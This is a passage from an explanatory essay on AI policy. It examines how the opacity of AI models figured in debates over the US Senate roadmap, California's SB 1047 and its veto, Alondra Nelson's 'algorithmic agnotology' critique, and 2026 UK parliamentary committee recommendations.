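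By May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues had dropped the idea of a firm requirement, and their roadmap only encouraged committees to consider explainability rules for high-risk uses. They were much more definite about funding, and endorsed the national security commission's figure of $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research. In practice, the roadmap was therefore close to the second argument, although the senators did not say that regulation should wait.

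### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, led to a more detailed argument about what developers can promise. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take steps to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. Russell and Bengio supported the bill.

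In a letter to Wiener dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) objected to a clause that required companies to certify, under penalty of perjury, the nature and size of the serious harms a model might cause. The firm wrote that officers would face an "untenable challenge" in deciding which risks to include, and could be prosecuted for leaving out something unlikely but terrible. It expected lawyers to recommend listing every possible risk, which would make the certifications less informative. It also wrote that the lack of standard measures of AI safety would make the required audits difficult.

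This applies the third argument to predicting a model's behaviour instead of explaining it. It is hard to reconcile with what the firm told President Biden nine months earlier. If the black-box problem had been solved, a company could have examined its model and described the risks with much more confidence.

The firm made a reasonable point about vague predictions but exaggerated the danger to honest officers. As it acknowledged in the letter, perjury requires a person to know the relevant facts and deliberately misstate them. An officer who wrote that the company was unsure about a risk would have been telling the truth. The bill also called for "reasonable assurance", which it distinguished from certainty.

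Later that month, lawmakers replaced the criminal penalties with civil ones, and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. A developer can take reasonable care without being able to guarantee a result, so the change addressed much of the objection. Anthropic and others had also asked for changes, so this one can't be attributed to Andreessen Horowitz alone.

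Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he gave several reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous.
- It could therefore give the public a false sense of security.
- It did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

None of these depends on how well anyone understands the models. Newsom did not write that developers could not explain or guarantee their models' behaviour, although opponents had made that argument to him. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. His position is closest to the fifth argument, since a state can gather such evidence by testing models and watching how people use them.

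### Whether companies hide behind the black box

At the British hearing in January 2026, Serban described leading models as "brittle black boxes that we do not fully understand". Later in the session, he said that companies were not being "fully honest" if they claimed they could not show a model's reasoning. An employer that used a model to reject a job applicant, for example, could let the applicant read the model's written reasoning. Serban admitted that this reasoning might not be accurate.

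Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for part of 2022 and led its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, has developed this suspicion into a general criticism. She calls what AI companies do "algorithmic agnotology". Harvard University's *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture* (2026) credits the historian Robert Proctor with the word "agnotology", which means the deliberate production of ignorance. According to Society + Technology at UW's *Tech Policy Lab's Distinguished Lecture emphasizes policies can offset AI's agnotology* (2025), Nelson compared AI companies to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries in an April 2025 lecture and urged her audience not to accept the unknown as inevitable.

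The essay *When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message* summarises a talk Nelson gave in 2026. She argued that companies blur the distinction between what nobody can know about AI and what they know but don't publish. The essay's examples of what companies withhold include research, the results of attempts to make a model misbehave, and internal monitoring logs. Companies also publish some safety information only on the day they release a model, too late for outsiders to examine it before the release. If a company answers every difficult question by citing the black box problem, the public may conclude that no answer exists.

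Russell's testimony includes an example of this behaviour, though from social media. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he had negotiated with a large platform for three years for access to its data, and that the company then withdrew. An official at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, told him that about nine other people had reported the same experience. The platform had the data Russell wanted, so the obstacle was the company's decision, not a gap in the science.

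Companies can reply that they really do not understand their models' internals. The scientific assessments described earlier reached the same conclusion, and academics with no models to sell helped write them. Companies also have honest reasons to withhold some information, since test results may help attackers misuse a model and a model's written reasoning may mislead readers, as in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment.

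This reply is convincing for questions about why a model gave a particular answer, but not for questions about what the company did. A developer knows which tests it ran, what the results were and who approved the release. It can disclose these facts, or give a specific reason for refusing, whatever the state of interpretability research. Nelson's criticism is also hard to apply to mechanistic interpretability, which fits neither of her categories neatly because companies are not hiding a full explanation of their models, but researchers may still find one.

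### What British MPs and peers recommended

The committee that heard Serban launched its inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law protects human rights from AI. Baroness Kennedy, a member, said in the January session that system designers had told the inquiry they often couldn't explain how or why AI produced a particular result. Another member, Sir Desmond Swayne, asked how reliably anyone could assess a model after its release, given how opaque it was. Serban recommended regular independent audits with full access to the model and its training data. All three witnesses thought the developers of foundation models, the general models that others build products on, should have specific duties to avoid risks to human rights.

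The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) followed on 14 September. The committee of MPs and peers wrote in the summary that AI systems are opaque, "the so-called 'black box'", and that people often don't know AI is affecting them. They said both make harm more likely, and called for a dedicated law and a new regulator. This is one of the clearest cases of legislators using the black-box claim as a reason for regulation, though they gave many other reasons, including discrimination, threats to privacy and gaps between existing regulators. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair, Alex Sobel, stressed the speed and complexity of AI's development and people's right to know when it is involved in decisions about them.

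The committee combined several of the five arguments. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee wanted high-risk systems to need approval before release, as the fifth argument would suggest. It also recommended banning very powerful systems that might cause widespread harm or escape human control. This is the first argument's conclusion, though the committee based it on the risk to human rights and not on poor understanding alone.

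Its main transparency duty was easier to meet. An organisation would have to say when it was using AI and give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". A bank could comply by saying that it uses AI to estimate whether applicants will repay, without explaining any individual score. The committee had complained that nobody knows why AI systems produce their results, but under this duty people would learn only what the systems are for.

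The government had two months to reply. On 1 December, the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) complained that the 14 November deadline had passed without a response. By then, Prime Minister Burnham had proposed the Manchester Compact. He used a version of the first argument's premise to support an international agreement on human control rather than a halt to development.

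A second parliamentary committee had reported in November. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of legal powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop dangerous systems. None of the ten headings mentions explaining a model's outputs. Regulators could use a power of access to study a model's internals, or just to run their own tests.
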